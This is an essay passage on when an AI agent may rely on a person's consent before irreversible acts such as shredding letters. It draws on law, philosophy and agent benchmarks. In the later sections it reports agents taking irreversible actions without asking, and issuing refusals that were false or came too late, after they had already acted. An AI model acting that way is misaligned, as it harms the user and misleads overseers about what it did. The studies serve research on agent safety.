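The right to withdraw consent is a reason to let people change their minds before an act, but it isn't a reason to rule out consent to irreversible harms. Witmer-Rich quotes the American judge Richard Posner on someone who agrees on Friday to have sex on Saturday: "You are privileged to change your mind at the last moment." That privilege does not have to continue after the last moment. If it had to, no consent would ever be valid, because nobody can withdraw permission for something that has already happened.

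Consent can be valid even if the person loses the ability to refuse before the act. A patient under general anaesthetic cannot refuse while the surgeon operates, and a living will may take effect when its author is unconscious. Witmer-Rich notes that criminal law accepts earlier consent in both cases. The patient's consent still stands because she never withdrew it, and she agreed to be unable to withdraw it for a while.

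Bea would be in a similar position if she told the agent to shred her letters during a ten-hour flight. The case would be different if the agent decided to shred them then because she would be out of reach, since she never agreed to lose those hours in which she could have refused. The standing-consent rule therefore has to stop the agent from cutting off her chance to refuse unless she has agreed to that.

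Dougherty describes an irreversible act that consent seems to permit. A woman who has recently become a hipster asks a friend for a trendy tattoo. The friend knows that fashions change and that the woman will regret it later. Dougherty thinks the friend may still give her the tattoo if she will enjoy it for long enough. He uses the case in his argument against dividing a life into person-stages.

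The proviso about enjoyment is hard to explain if only consent matters, because how long she enjoyed the tattoo would then be irrelevant. Dougherty does not say what the friend should do if she would hate it by morning. Perhaps her consent would still be valid, but the friend would have a good reason to say no. Or perhaps valid consent to lasting harm requires some benefit to the person. The first answer fits the harm limit better. Bea's permission stops the shredding from counting towards H_Bea, but a considerate agent may still suggest keeping the papers in a drawer instead.

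A surgeon cannot put an appendix back, and a hairdresser cannot reattach cut hair, although more will grow. Either would wrong a person who had not consented, but consent removes the wrong. Sun observes that a patient needs to know much more about an operation than a customer needs to know about a haircut, because more is at stake. Irreversibility does not invalidate consent in either case, so a defender of a ban on consenting to irreversible harms needs some further reason.

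### Severity

Some harms may be too serious for anyone to permit. Hyams (2011), in *When Consent Doesn't Work*, calls this a substantive limit because it concerns what a person consents to. Procedural limits concern the person's options, information and competence when they consent. His examples of disputed substantive limits include the case of Armin Meiwes, a German tried in 2003 and 2004 for killing and eating a willing victim.

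Criminal law limits the harms to which people can consent. Feinberg notes in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* that a victim's consent is no defence to homicide or to mayhem, which means disabling someone. English law goes further. In *R v Brown* (1993), the House of Lords upheld, by three votes to two, the convictions of a group of men who had injured one another in consensual sadomasochistic sex. The majority held that consent could excuse such injuries only if there was a good reason for the activity, and they found none. The men's injuries were not permanent, yet the judges accepted that people can consent to tattooing, which is permanent, as well as to surgery and boxing. Permanence therefore did not determine whether consent was a defence.

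Severity does not explain the ruling either, since a boxer or a surgeon can do much worse damage. Hyams offers a better explanation, that substantive limits on consent are paternalistic and stop people from agreeing to things that are never, or hardly ever, good for them. This explains why someone can consent to an amputation but perhaps not to torture.

Many people reject paternalism, however. John Stuart Mill objected, in a passage that Witmer-Rich quotes, that society has to judge a person's interests from outside by general presumptions, which may be wrong or, even if right, misapplied to an individual. The men in *Brown* could say that the court could learn little about them from a presumption about what is good for people.

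Feinberg treats the severity of a harm as a reason to check whether the choice is really the person's own. In his example, a policeman who sees a man about to chop off his own hand may stop him by force, because hardly anyone in his right mind would choose to do this. But the man can then go before a tribunal, which must let him proceed if the evidence shows that he is calm, competent and free, and still wants to do it. The tribunal judges whether the choice is really his, not whether it is wise, and it requires stronger evidence when the choice is harder to believe.

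Arneson reports that Feinberg later held that the larger and more irreversible a harm would be, the more voluntary the choice must be. Hyams notes that people think about competence in a similar way. A little girl can validly buy a chocolate mouse, but many people would want her parents' agreement before she had surgery. On both accounts, Bea needs to decide more carefully about her letters than about her boxes, but she can still choose to destroy the letters.

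Arneson thinks Feinberg gives choice too much weight. Every right covers trivial cases as well as serious ones. The right against theft, for instance, protects even a spare shirt button. A law requiring seat belts and a religious government that dictates how everyone must live both interfere with people for their own good, but the seat belt law restricts them very little. Arneson calls an absolute refusal to interfere "fanaticism" when the interference is slight and the person has an enormous amount to lose.

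This makes a ban on what agents may do easier to defend than the criminal ban in *Brown*. If the agent refuses to shred Bea's letters, nobody punishes her and she can shred them herself. Feinberg's absolute rule covered only criminal law, and Arneson notes that Feinberg accepted taxes meant to discourage smoking. But a refusal is a greater restriction on someone who cannot do the task without the agent, such as a person too ill to reach the shredder.

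### Losing the power to choose later

Mill himself made an exception for people who sell themselves into slavery. In the passage that Sneddon quotes, Mill argues that we let a man dispose of himself for the sake of his freedom, and that the sale defeats this purpose. The principle of freedom, he says, cannot require that someone be "free not to be free". He adds that when a person stays in a situation voluntarily, we can presume that it suits them, but once a man has sold himself, we can no longer infer this from his staying.

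The philosopher Gerald Dworkin develops Mill's argument into a limited defence of paternalism. According to Sneddon, Dworkin's main reason for refusing to allow a contract for perpetual servitude is to preserve the person's liberty to make future choices. Dworkin's *Paternalism* also lists the refusal to enforce such contracts among the rules that people justify on paternalistic grounds, alongside laws against gambling and duelling.

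Feinberg sees no paradox in using freedom to give up freedom, which he compares to the United Kingdom renouncing its sovereignty over India. As Witmer-Rich explains, Feinberg regards freedom as one good among many. Some people have lived well with little of it, and rational people may trade a large part of it for contentment.

This answers the charge of contradiction, but not the point about evidence. Suppose a man trades his freedom for contentment and is then miserable. If he could leave, doing so would show that the bargain had failed. But the bargain is irrevocable, so he has to stay, and others may keep citing his original agreement as proof that he wanted this life.

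The slavery case supports the standing-consent rule more than it supports a ban. Slavery is a continuing effect, so each day has its own commit point. Someone may agree to work for nothing tomorrow if they can stop the day after. The law does not let others hold them to the agreement once they object. In the earlier table, slavery belongs in the column where a person cannot withdraw.

Mill's reasoning supports a ban only where a single act would destroy a person's ability to choose, and so to refuse anything later, as killing or severe brain damage would. The argument is less convincing for a dying patient who has few choices left to preserve. Hyams counts consent to being killed among the questions on which people deeply disagree.

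Shredding the letters takes away one option but leaves Bea's power to run her life intact. Every irreversible act closes off some option, so if losing an option were enough to trigger Mill's exception, it would also cover the tattoo. A closer parallel to slavery would be a document she could never cancel that let the agent dispose of anything she ever owned. Each disposal might be minor, but together they could leave her with no say over her belongings.

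Some people do have good reasons to bind themselves. Witmer-Rich describes an alcoholic who agrees in advance that someone may take her car keys by force if she has more than a few drinks. Criminal law tends to uphold such agreements if the person reasonably expects her judgement to be much worse later. Such cases seem to favour the ordinary-consent rule, which lets people declare a permission final.

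But taking the keys prevents an irreversible harm, and she can have them back in the morning. Bea could likewise tell the agent to ignore any order to shred that she sends after midnight. If that instruction turned out to be a mistake, the letters would still exist the next day. Telling the agent to ignore any order to stop would be much more dangerous.

### Information that Bea did not have

Bea cannot know today how much she will miss the letters in ten years. Sun thinks that such ignorance prevents people from making consent irrevocable, but she also holds that their consent is valid until they withdraw it. The hipster knew no more about her own future tastes than Bea does about hers. If ignorance of facts that nobody could know made consent invalid, people could not consent to anything with lasting results.

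Hyams argues that the cause of a person's ignorance matters more than the ignorance itself. In one of his examples, Harry burns Sally's newspaper, so she does not learn that the housing market has crashed. She then buys his house at a price she would otherwise have refused. Her consent is ineffective because Harry violated her right to the newspaper and so caused her mistake. If she had not bothered to read it, her consent would be effective.

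Two principles explain this verdict. People who violate or threaten to violate someone's rights should not gain by it, and their victims should not lose. Consent transfers or waives rights, so we cancel the gain and the loss by treating the consent as void. Similarly, a gunman who makes someone hand over a bicycle has the bicycle but no right to it.

How much the agent must tell Bea depends on what she has a right to know. Hyams sets out three common views:

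| What the person consenting has a right to | If the agent has found a letter in the bundle that Bea has forgotten |
|---|---|
| Nothing, unless the other side vouches for its claims | It may keep quiet |
| Not to be misled | It may keep quiet, but not tell her that the bundle is all junk |
| Relevant facts that the other side has or could reasonably obtain | It must tell her, or her permission is ineffective |

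Hyams does not choose between them. The last view is the safest for an irreversible effect, because if Bea discovers the omission a week later, she cannot get the letter back.

Hyams's argument does not support a ban. He says that it explains procedural limits, and he leaves limits on consent to torture to paternalism. But it does give the agent a reason to look for defects in consent before an irreversible act. If the owner of the bicycle proves the next day that the gunman threatened him, he can get it back. Suppose Bea proves the next day that she agreed to the shredding only because a housemate threatened to destroy her passport. Her consent was ineffective, but she cannot get the letters back. On Hyams's principles, her consent was ineffective even if the agent knew nothing about the threat, because it is enough that she was the victim of it.

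### Effects on people who did not consent

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three ways the law can protect a person's entitlement to something. Under a property rule, others must get the owner's agreement, at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, others may take or damage the thing without the owner's agreement if they pay an amount set by someone else, such as a court. If an entitlement is inalienable, the owner cannot sell it even to a willing buyer.

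A harm limit that Bea can waive resembles a property rule, since the agent needs her agreement to exceed it. If she cannot waive the limit, her protection is inalienable. Calabresi and Melamed's grounds for inalienability include paternalism and effects on third parties. For example, a landowner who sells to a polluter may harm so many neighbours that they cannot practically organise to pay the owner not to sell.

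This is a non-paternalistic reason for a ban, but it applies only when the agent cannot ask everyone affected. If some of Bea's letters contain her sister's secrets, the agent can ask her sister too, so there is no need to stop Bea from waiving her own limit. Publishing letters that mention dozens of people, some of them untraceable, is more like the sale to the polluter.

Calabresi and Melamed also count the distress of people upset by what others agree to, such as selling a kidney, as a ground for a ban, but it is a weaker one. Suppose a housemate loves old documents and hates to see any letter destroyed. Feinberg would allow the criminal law to prevent offence only if almost anyone would feel it and nobody could reasonably avoid it. Many people throw away old letters without shocking anyone, and the housemate can leave the room. If his distress could override Bea's consent, she would no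 longer be free to dispose of her own letters.

### When an AI agent relies on the consent

An agent may be worse than a person at telling whether consent is valid. Dougherty observes that someone who is with a person can see whether she is of sound mind, but the storeroom agent may have only a text message. Feinberg lists misinformation, excitement, drink and pressure from others among the things that make a choice less than fully voluntary, and the agent might not be able to detect any of them from the words "just shred them all".

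Some defects in consent are hard to judge even when the facts are known. Hyams suggests that a threat makes consent ineffective when it leaves the person no reasonable alternative. If Judy threatens to steal £50 from Punch unless he gives her £40, it is reasonable for him to pay, so his consent is ineffective. If she demands £100 not to steal the £50, it is much less clear that the threat explains his consent. To apply this test to Bea, the agent would need to know what her housemate had threatened and how the threatened loss compared with losing the letters.

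Agents can also overlook a withdrawal, as POLAR's search for words of agreement might and several models in Santos-Grueiro's experiments did.

An agent may also apply the same rule to many people, which makes Mill's complaint about general presumptions more serious. A ban would treat someone who has wanted for years to destroy a violent ex-husband's letters the same as someone who is angry after a quarrel. But a permissive rule is just as general. If the agent takes "get rid of all that" as consent to shredding, it will destroy the papers of everyone who uses the phrase loosely, whereas a removal man who makes this mistake destroys one customer's papers. The number of people affected is therefore a reason to examine any rule carefully, but it doesn't favour a ban.

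### A ban or a case-by-case test

Suppose an agent clears 1,000 storerooms like Bea's, and every owner has agreed to the shredding. At the 20% rate used before, 200 owners would later withdraw consent if they still could, and each of them loses 60 units if the agent shreds at once. Shredding is worth 10 units in each storeroom, which is 1 unit more than moving the letters to a drawer.

Suppose also that a case-by-case test examines each permission. It catches 160 of the 200 owners who would change their minds, and wrongly turns down 80 of the 800 who would not. Like the other figures, these are invented. The last two columns add up the units lost through both kinds of error:

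| Rule | Letters destroyed that the owner would miss | Refusals to owners who would never mind | Loss if there is no drawer | Loss if a drawer would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 800 | 8,000 | 800 |
| Accept every permission | 200 | 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Test each permission | 40 | 80 | 3,200 | 2,480 |

If the letters could not be stored in a drawer instead, the test does much better than the ban, although it allows the destruction of letters that 40 people would have wanted back. The ban does better if a drawer would be enough. To beat it with the same 80 wrongful refusals, the test would have to miss fewer than 12 of the 200. We can use these totals to compare rules in advance, but they do not mean that a housemate's gain may offset a loss that an owner has refused to accept.

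The drawer matters because it may offer a less risky route to the owner's goal, which is one factor Feinberg considers in judging whether a risk is reasonable. He also considers how likely and how serious the harm is, how likely the person is to achieve their goal, and how much the goal matters to them. Outsiders can often assess whether there is another route, but Feinberg warns that they are bad at judging how much a goal matters to someone else. Some owners want nobody ever to read their letters, and for them a drawer is no substitute. A ban that seems to do little harm on average may therefore deny a person what she asked for.

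A test should therefore assess the quality of the decision. The agent could check that Bea knows what is in the bundle, that nobody is pressing her and that she has considered the drawer. It should not refuse because it thinks people ought to keep family letters. Feinberg also gives the final decision to a tribunal, not to the policeman who intervened. The storeroom agent earns 10 units when the answer is yes, so a doubtful case should go to someone with nothing to gain. That procedure would be far too elaborate for a haircut or a bag of leaflets, and Feinberg's principle allows a simpler one when the choice is less surprising.

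### Which rule suits which harm

No single rule suits every effect:

| Harm | Rule that the arguments favour | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable, such as moving boxes | Ordinary consent, until the agent hears a refusal | Someone can correct a mistake cheaply |
| Compensable, such as selling a chair | Ordinary consent, including binding contracts | Money can make good a mistake, and a buyer may rely on the deal |
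| Irreversible loss of one's own property, such as the letters | Standing consent, with a check on the decision | The owner can decide, but nobody can correct a mistake |
| Lasting change to the body, such as a tattoo or surgery | Standing consent, never irrevocable | Consent can permit the change, but earlier consent should not override a refusal |
| Death or loss of the ability to choose | A ban on AI agents | No later refusal is possible, and the agent may have misjudged the consent |
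| Irreversible harm to several people | Consent from each of them, or a ban if the agent cannot ask them all | One person cannot waive another's limit |

The ban on killing is the most open to dispute, because anyone who thinks a competent adult may consent to die will see it as paternalistic. But the ban applies only to AI agents, so human doctors and courts can still decide such cases, with safeguards like Feinberg's tribunal. It only rules out an agent acting on its own reading of a person's consent.

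People also disagree about whether Bea could make her permission to shred the letters final. Sun allows irrevocable consent over some property, such as a gift, and Feinberg's view would allow it generally. But a gift gives its new owner a claim to it, and nobody acquires the letters when the agent shreds them. The case for holding Bea to her permission is therefore weak, unless she has a good reason to distrust her later judgement. For example, she might have promised a dying friend that she would destroy his letters, and fear that she will lose her nerve. Even then, Dougherty's rule of present dissent would require the agent to stop if she refused, while Feinberg's view could allow it to continue.

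## Time limits, waiting periods and final confirmation

The standing-consent rule requires Bea's permission to be in force at the commit point, but the agent usually has to infer this from an earlier message and her silence since. Four measures make the inference safer. Her permission can expire. The agent can also wait before acting on it, ask for consent in stages that start with the steps easiest to undo, and ask her again just before the commit point. Medical law uses all four for decisions far more serious than Bea's.

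### Permission that runs out

A time limit on consent guards against an agent acting on outdated permission. If Bea agreed to the shredding in March and the agent doesn't do it until October, she may have forgotten the conversation, or her reasons may no longer apply. If her permission expires after a week, the agent has to ask again, and Bea doesn't have to remember to withdraw it. But the time limit doesn't help her if she changes her mind on the second day, and it gives an agent that gains from shredding another reason to hurry.

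The effect of an expiry date depends on what happens once the permission lapses. UK clinics may store eggs, sperm and embryos for up to 55 years, but patients must renew their consent every ten years. The High Court judge Morgan (2026) describes the renewal procedure in *AA and Others v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority*. The clinic must write to the patient more than a year before the ten years end. If the patient hasn't renewed by then, the clinic must write again and warn that it will dispose of the material. The patient then has six months to reply. The law treats silence as withdrawal only if the clinic has sent both notices. After that, the clinic may keep embryos for another six months, but it apparently must remove eggs and sperm at once.

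In December 2024, an emergency court order stopped several clinics from destroying material for which patients had not renewed consent in time. *Embryos & "expired" consent* (Pein, 2026) reports that the court found administrative failures at the clinics. According to Browne Jacobson's *High Court ruling saves fertility patients' chance of parenthood*, a two-year extension during the pandemic had also caused confusion. The judge found it hard to believe that Parliament meant people to lose the chance of parenthood "by the ticking of a clock", and granted 14 of the 15 applications.

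Today's Family Lawyer's *Fertility patients win battle to save embryos* reports that the fifteenth couple had asked their clinic to destroy an embryo. The clinic kept it by mistake, and the couple later changed their minds. Progress Educational Trust's *High Court allows patients to keep frozen embryos, eggs and sperm* quotes the judge, who called this "a change of consent" and not a renewal.

Expiry dates suit permission to destroy something much better than permission to keep it. If consent to shred letters expires, the letters remain intact. But when consent to keep an embryo expires, the clinic destroys the embryo, so a safeguard against outdated consent can itself cause an irreversible loss. If the agent were storing Bea's letters and her permission expired, it should return them or keep storing them, because throwing them away would require separate permission.

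### What waiting is worth

A waiting period protects people from decisions they would soon regret. Two economics papers from 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, explain why waiting can be worthwhile even for someone who isn't averse to risk. Suppose a planner can build on wild land now or later, and will learn more about the land's value in the meantime. The planner can use that information only if they wait, because building can't be undone. Comparing the average gains and losses expected today ignores this advantage of waiting, so it favours the irreversible choice too often.

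The storeroom figures show the size of the effect. Suppose again that the gain of 10 units and the possible loss of 60 are both Bea's own. If the agent waits n days and then shreds the letters unless she has withdrawn, the expected value is

$$V(n) = 10\,\big(1 - 0.2\,(1 - 2^{-n})\big) - 60\,(0.2 \times 2^{-n}) - n$$

The first term is the gain from the shelf, which Bea gets unless she withdraws within n days. The second is the loss if she would have withdrawn later, and the third is the price of delay. This formula charges for the delay even if she withdraws, because she has gone without the space either way. It simplifies to

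$$V(n) = 8 - 10 \times 2^{-n} - n$$

The first day of waiting saves 5 units of expected loss and costs 1. The second saves 2.5, the third 1.25 and the fourth only 0.625, so the agent should stop after three. The last two columns of the table each change one assumption:

| Days before shredding | Original figures | Only a 2% chance that she ever withdraws | She learns nothing new in these days |
|---|---|---|---|
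| 0 | −2 | 8.8 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | 8.3 | −3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 7.55 | −4 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 6.68 | −5 |
| 4 | 3.375 | 5.74 | −6 |

Never shredding is worth 0, so on the original figures waiting turns an act the agent should refuse into a worthwhile one. Waiting helps only because Bea's answer can still change the outcome. If the agent committed today to shredding the letters on day three whatever she said, the plan would be worth −5. Letting her answer change the plan adds 8.75 units. Economists, following Arrow and Fisher, call this kind of gain quasi-option value.

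If Bea is almost sure she wants the letters shredded, waiting only delays her use of the shelf. Waiting also doesn't help if she learns nothing in the meantime. If only her sister's visit next month could change her mind, a three-day pause delays the shredding without making it any safer, and the agent should either wait for the visit or leave the letters alone. Putting the letters in her bedroom drawer, worth about 9 units, is still better than every option in the table.

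### Thirty days before sterilisation

The US government requires a waiting period before sterilisation in programmes it supports. It introduced its consent rules in the 1970s, after publicly funded clinics sterilised poor women without valid consent. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older* (text current to June 2026) requires at least 30 and at most 180 days between consent and the operation. The minimum falls to 72 hours for emergency abdominal surgery or a premature birth, but for a premature birth the patient must also have consented at least 30 days before the due date.

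For Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) makes the same limits a condition of federal payment. It also sets out a consent form on which the patient declares that she can change her mind at any time without losing benefits or medical care. This declaration matters as much as the 30-day wait, because the wait doesn't protect a patient who thinks that she has already committed herself or that she would lose her treatment if she refused.

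Together, the two limits can exclude people who have never changed their minds. Many women want the operation straight after giving birth. For a birth in week 40, a patient has to sign between about the 15th and 35th weeks of pregnancy. If she signs at 12 weeks, her consent expires in the 38th week, and if she signs at 37 weeks, the 30-day wait ends after the birth. *Final Federal Sterilization Consent Recommendations* (2023) proposes letting consent last a year, because many people's forms expire before they can get the operation. It keeps some time limit because people's plans change and an expiry date prompts a new conversation.

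We can't judge the 30-day waiting period by how many patients later cancel, because some of them avoid an operation they would have regretted and others just miss the appointment. A designer who adds a waiting period to an agent has the same problem. If Bea stops answering after the third reminder, the agent can't tell whether she has had second thoughts or has lost patience with it.

### Consent in stages

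Staged consent means that the person decides again before each step that is harder to undo. The storeroom agent could move Bea's boxes on Monday, advertise the chair on Tuesday once she has seen the cleared space, and ask about the letters last. She learns from the early steps while mistakes are still easy to correct. By Thursday she may find that moving the boxes alone has freed enough room.

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) works this way in the UK, with separate consents for creating, storing and using an embryo. *Evans v. the United Kingdom* (2007), a European Court of Human Rights judgment, shows what can go wrong. In October 2001, doctors told Natallie Evans that they would have to remove her ovaries, which had pre-cancerous tumours. She asked about freezing unfertilised eggs, but her clinic did not offer it, and her partner assured her that they would not split up. In an hour-long appointment,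 a nurse explained that either of them could withdraw consent until an embryo was in her womb. The clinic created six embryos in November, and surgeons removed her ovaries two weeks later. The couple separated the following May, and in July her partner asked the clinic to destroy the embryos.

Evans argued that her former partner's power to withdraw consent should allow exceptions. The Court saw no possible compromise, because either he would become a father against his will or she would lose her only chance of a genetically related child. JURIST's *Europe rights court rules UK woman cannot implant embryos without consent* (2007) reports that the Court ruled against her.

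Both partners went through the stages in the same order, but she reached the point of no return earlier. She had no way back once her ovaries were removed, because the clinic had already fertilised all eleven eggs it collected. He could still withdraw his consent eight months after fertilisation. European countries also disagree about how late withdrawal should be allowed. At the time of the judgment, Austria and Estonia let the man withdraw only until fertilisation, Germany and Italy normally let neither partner withdraw after it, and Denmark and France let either withdraw until implantation.

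A designer therefore has to order the steps by how hard they are to undo for each person affected. Cancelling the housemate's storage unit may be a poor early step, even if it looks easy, because he may not get the unit back. Working in steps can also build up pressure to agree. When everything except her letters has left the room, Bea may say yes because refusing would make the week's work look pointless. The agent can reduce this pressure by telling her at the start that each step is worth taking on its own.

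Withdrawing consent can itself lead to something irreversible. When Evans's partner withdrew consent, the clinic came under a legal duty to destroy the embryos, and only a court order preserved them. UK law now allows time for second thoughts. According to *Embryo on Separation* (2024), a guide by the family lawyers' organisation Resolution, a disagreement between the two people starts a twelve-month cooling-off period, during which the clinic may continue to store the embryos but cannot use them in treatment.

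### A last question before the commit point

Final confirmation catches a change of mind that the person hasn't mentioned, which the other three devices miss. Canada's law on assisted dying requires the doctor or nurse practitioner to offer the patient a chance to withdraw the request, and to obtain express consent, immediately before giving the drugs.

Some people who had approval to die chose an earlier death than they wanted because they expected to lose the capacity to give the required confirmation. Audrey Parker, a woman with advanced cancer, publicised the problem when she died in this way in 2018. In 2021 the Canadian parliament added a waiver for patients who have already qualified and whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable. They can agree in writing that the doctor may go ahead on a set day if they have lost capacity by then.

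A patient who signs the waiver agrees in advance that the doctor need not ask for final confirmation, but keeps the right to refuse. If the patient resists by words, sounds or gestures, the doctor must stop, although an involuntary response to touch does not count as resistance. This is close to Sun's view of euthanasia requests signed before dementia.

Even if Bea has told the agent to shred the sack during a flight without asking her again, it must stop if she sends "wait" from the airport.

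### A fixed rule for irreversible actions

In May 2026 *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* proposed a rule for robots that combines a score with a fixed requirement. The score estimates how far a permission has drifted from what the person meant:

$$\Gamma = \alpha \cdot IR + \beta \cdot \hat{\Delta}t + \gamma \cdot \hat{D} + \lambda \cdot A$$

IR is how irreversible the action is, Δt is the age of the consent as a share of its maximum lifetime, D is the number of robots the consent has passed through as a share of the maximum, and A is how vague the consent was. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. The robot asks for consent again if the weighted total exceeds a threshold.

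In the paper's example, a patient agrees to "daily care assistance", and the task passes through three robots until one is about to give her a pill. Her consent is three hours old and valid for up to eight. With a weight of 0.4 on irreversibility and 0.2 on each of the other factors, the score is 0.495, which is above the threshold of 0.45, so the robot has to ask for confirmation.

With the same weights, the score would allow a single robot to shred Bea's letters if she gave it a clear instruction and it acted at once. Even if shredding gets the highest possible rating for irreversibility, the total is 0.4 + 0 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.44, just under the threshold, because fresh, precise consent offsets the permanence of the act. This is why the proposal's requirement of fresh human consent before any irreversible action overrides the score. In another of the proposal's examples, a resident asks a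 household robot to "keep the house tidy", and a second robot prepares to throw out expired food. The system halts the disposal and asks the resident about the specific items.

The rule is easy to state and to check, but nobody has tried it on a working robot. Its irreversible tier includes physical contact with a vulnerable person, so a care robot might have to ask every time it helped someone out of a chair. The proposal does not yet model withdrawal of consent.

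The developers of the leading models leave more to the model's judgement than the robotics rule does, under which the robot stops at every irreversible action. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for special caution with destructive actions and says the moment just before one is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. In its September 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to control and communicate the side effects of their actions. An agent that follows this guidance has to recognise for itself when to pause.

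### Do agents ask before they act?

Agents often fail to recognise when they should refuse or ask. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by one change that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records. A model passes only if it acts on the original task and holds back on the changed one, so always acting and always refusing both score zero.

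The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. Models did the right thing in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should not. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was better at holding back than at acting. Developers have since released newer models, and each model attempted each task only once, but the weakness appeared in every model family tested.

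Models were no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of such tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Models do not seem to ask first just because an action is permanent, so something else, such as a fixed rule or the tool itself, has to make them ask.

Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where models should have held back, they gave a refusal that was false or too late, usually after they had already acted. In Bea's case, the agent would shred her letters and then send her a message saying it had decided to leave them alone.

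*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) examines what prompts an agent to stop. Under its standard, every claim behind an action must meet one of three conditions: the agent has seen that it is true, the user has settled it when asked, or the agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. The third condition cannot be met when the action is irreversible.

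In their main test, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations fit the name. Zhao and colleagues varied what the search returned, in this task and 15 like it. The table shows how often agents went ahead:

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Newest Claude and GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
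| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models are much better at following up on a warning, but without one they act almost as often as they do when there is no second record. A better model will not fix this, because nothing the agent has seen shows whether a second record exists. For example, if two housemates each have a blue sack in the storeroom and the inventory lists only one, the agent has no reason to ask which sack Bea meant.

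When Zhao and colleagues added an undo tool for 13 of the earlier agents, those that had held back acted more often. Twelve agents went ahead despite a count of two records, and 11 of them told the user about the other record in at most half of those runs. A user who wasn't told would have had no reason to undo a mistake, even though the tool made it possible.

### Prompts that people approve without reading

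If an agent asks about everything, people soon start answering carelessly. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Ashley Zlatinov, a policy head at Anthropic, warned that asking for approval every 15 or 20 seconds could lead to "consent fatigue", like the habit of dismissing cookie banners. The robotics proposal raises the same concern and leaves the right threshold to future studies.

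These are predictions, and the measurements are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. That could mean they had stopped reading, or that 93% of the requests were harmless. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) gives better evidence on what people ignore, because a browser warning tells them not to continue. In a study of over 25 million warnings, users clicked past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections and about 33% of Firefox's. The gap suggests that a warning's design can matter as much as people's patience.

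Asking Bea to confirm can leave her worse off than not asking if she approves without thinking. If the agent doesn't ask, the log contains only last week's permission, and everyone can see that it is old. But if she taps "approve" while looking for her keys, the log records fresh consent seconds before the shredding, and the agent and her housemates will then rely on an answer she never thought about.

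Jenkins and colleagues make the related, more general point that a human overseer nominally in charge also needs the information to understand the situation and the power and authority to step in. An agent can undermine this by working faster than anyone can review, or by describing its plans so confidently that people stop questioning them. "Finishing the storeroom now, OK?" gives Bea almost nothing to judge. To ask a useful question, the agent would name the sack, say that it holds about 300 letters, mention the drawer and warn that nobody can restore them.

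The answer to a confirmation question must also be able to reveal a mistake. Zhao and colleagues changed a simulated shop so that two customers shared a name and postcode. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest models noticed the problem in some conversations, asked the user and then made 14 changes. In none of these cases had the user's answer identified a single account, and in ten it could not have done so. A search that returned no account until the user gave the right street address ruled out changes to the wrong account, provided the user knew the address and answered truthfully. With this search, agents completed as many tasks as when only one customer had that name and postcode.

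The agent should therefore save its questions for the steps that need them. It can move Bea's boxes and tell her afterwards. It can agree with Bea on a lowest price for the chair once, instead of asking about every offer. That leaves one question about the letters, in a form she hasn't learned to dismiss. The earlier replay of recorded agent runs had about 1.6 approval requests per ordinary run, which suggests that asking this few questions is realistic for short tasks. In a job that lasts a week, the agent would need to group its questions more tightly.

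### When Bea cannot be reached

If the agent asks and gets no answer, it should do whatever leaves the decision open, which here means keeping the letters. Bea's silence may mean that she agrees, that she is asleep or that she has lost her phone, and the agent can't tell which. The housemates lose some shelf space in the meantime, unless the agent can move the letters somewhere she has already approved.

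The agent should also try to reduce the chance that it gets no reply. After the embryo case, the UK fertility regulator, the HFEA, stressed that patients and clinics need to keep contact details up to date, even years after treatment. The storeroom agent could ask Bea at the start how to reach her and whether anyone else may decide for her. Her brother doesn't gain authority over the letters just because he is easier to reach. If Bea has died or lost the capacity to decide, more reminders are pointless, and the agent should leave the letters for whoever has the legal right to deal with them. Similarly, UK storage law allows a clinic to keep an embryo for up to ten more years on the patient's existing consent if the patient dies or loses capacity during the renewal period.

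Bea can decide in advance what her silence will mean. If she tells the agent, "If you haven't heard from me by Friday, shred them," she is giving permission, and the agent may rely on it as long as she understood it and has said nothing since that suggests a refusal. "If you don't reply by Friday, I'll shred them" is different because the agent wrote it and Bea may never have seen it, so a missed email would count as consent. The embryo rules come close to this, but they still require two written notices and a grace period of several months.

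Waiting can itself cause irreversible harm. If a pipe bursts above the shelf while Bea is on her flight, the letters will be ruined before she lands. The agent should carry them somewhere dry, even if she has told it not to touch them, because her instruction was almost certainly meant to protect them and she can move them back when she gets home. It still has no permission to read them, photograph them or decide which ones are worth saving first.

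## Repair and compensation after withdrawal

Suppose Bea withdraws all her permissions on Wednesday evening. By then her boxes are in the hall, a stranger has bought her chair, and half of her 300 letters are in shreds. The advert for the chair is still online and still shows her phone number. The agent has to leave the remaining letters alone, and it has four remedies for what it has already done:

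| Remedy | What Bea gets | What the agent must have prepared | In the storeroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore | The earlier state | A saved copy or record and authority to put it back, or a cancellation window that is still open | The boxes return to their shelf |
| Compensate | Something else that makes good the loss | An agreed equivalent and someone to pay for it | Money for the chair |
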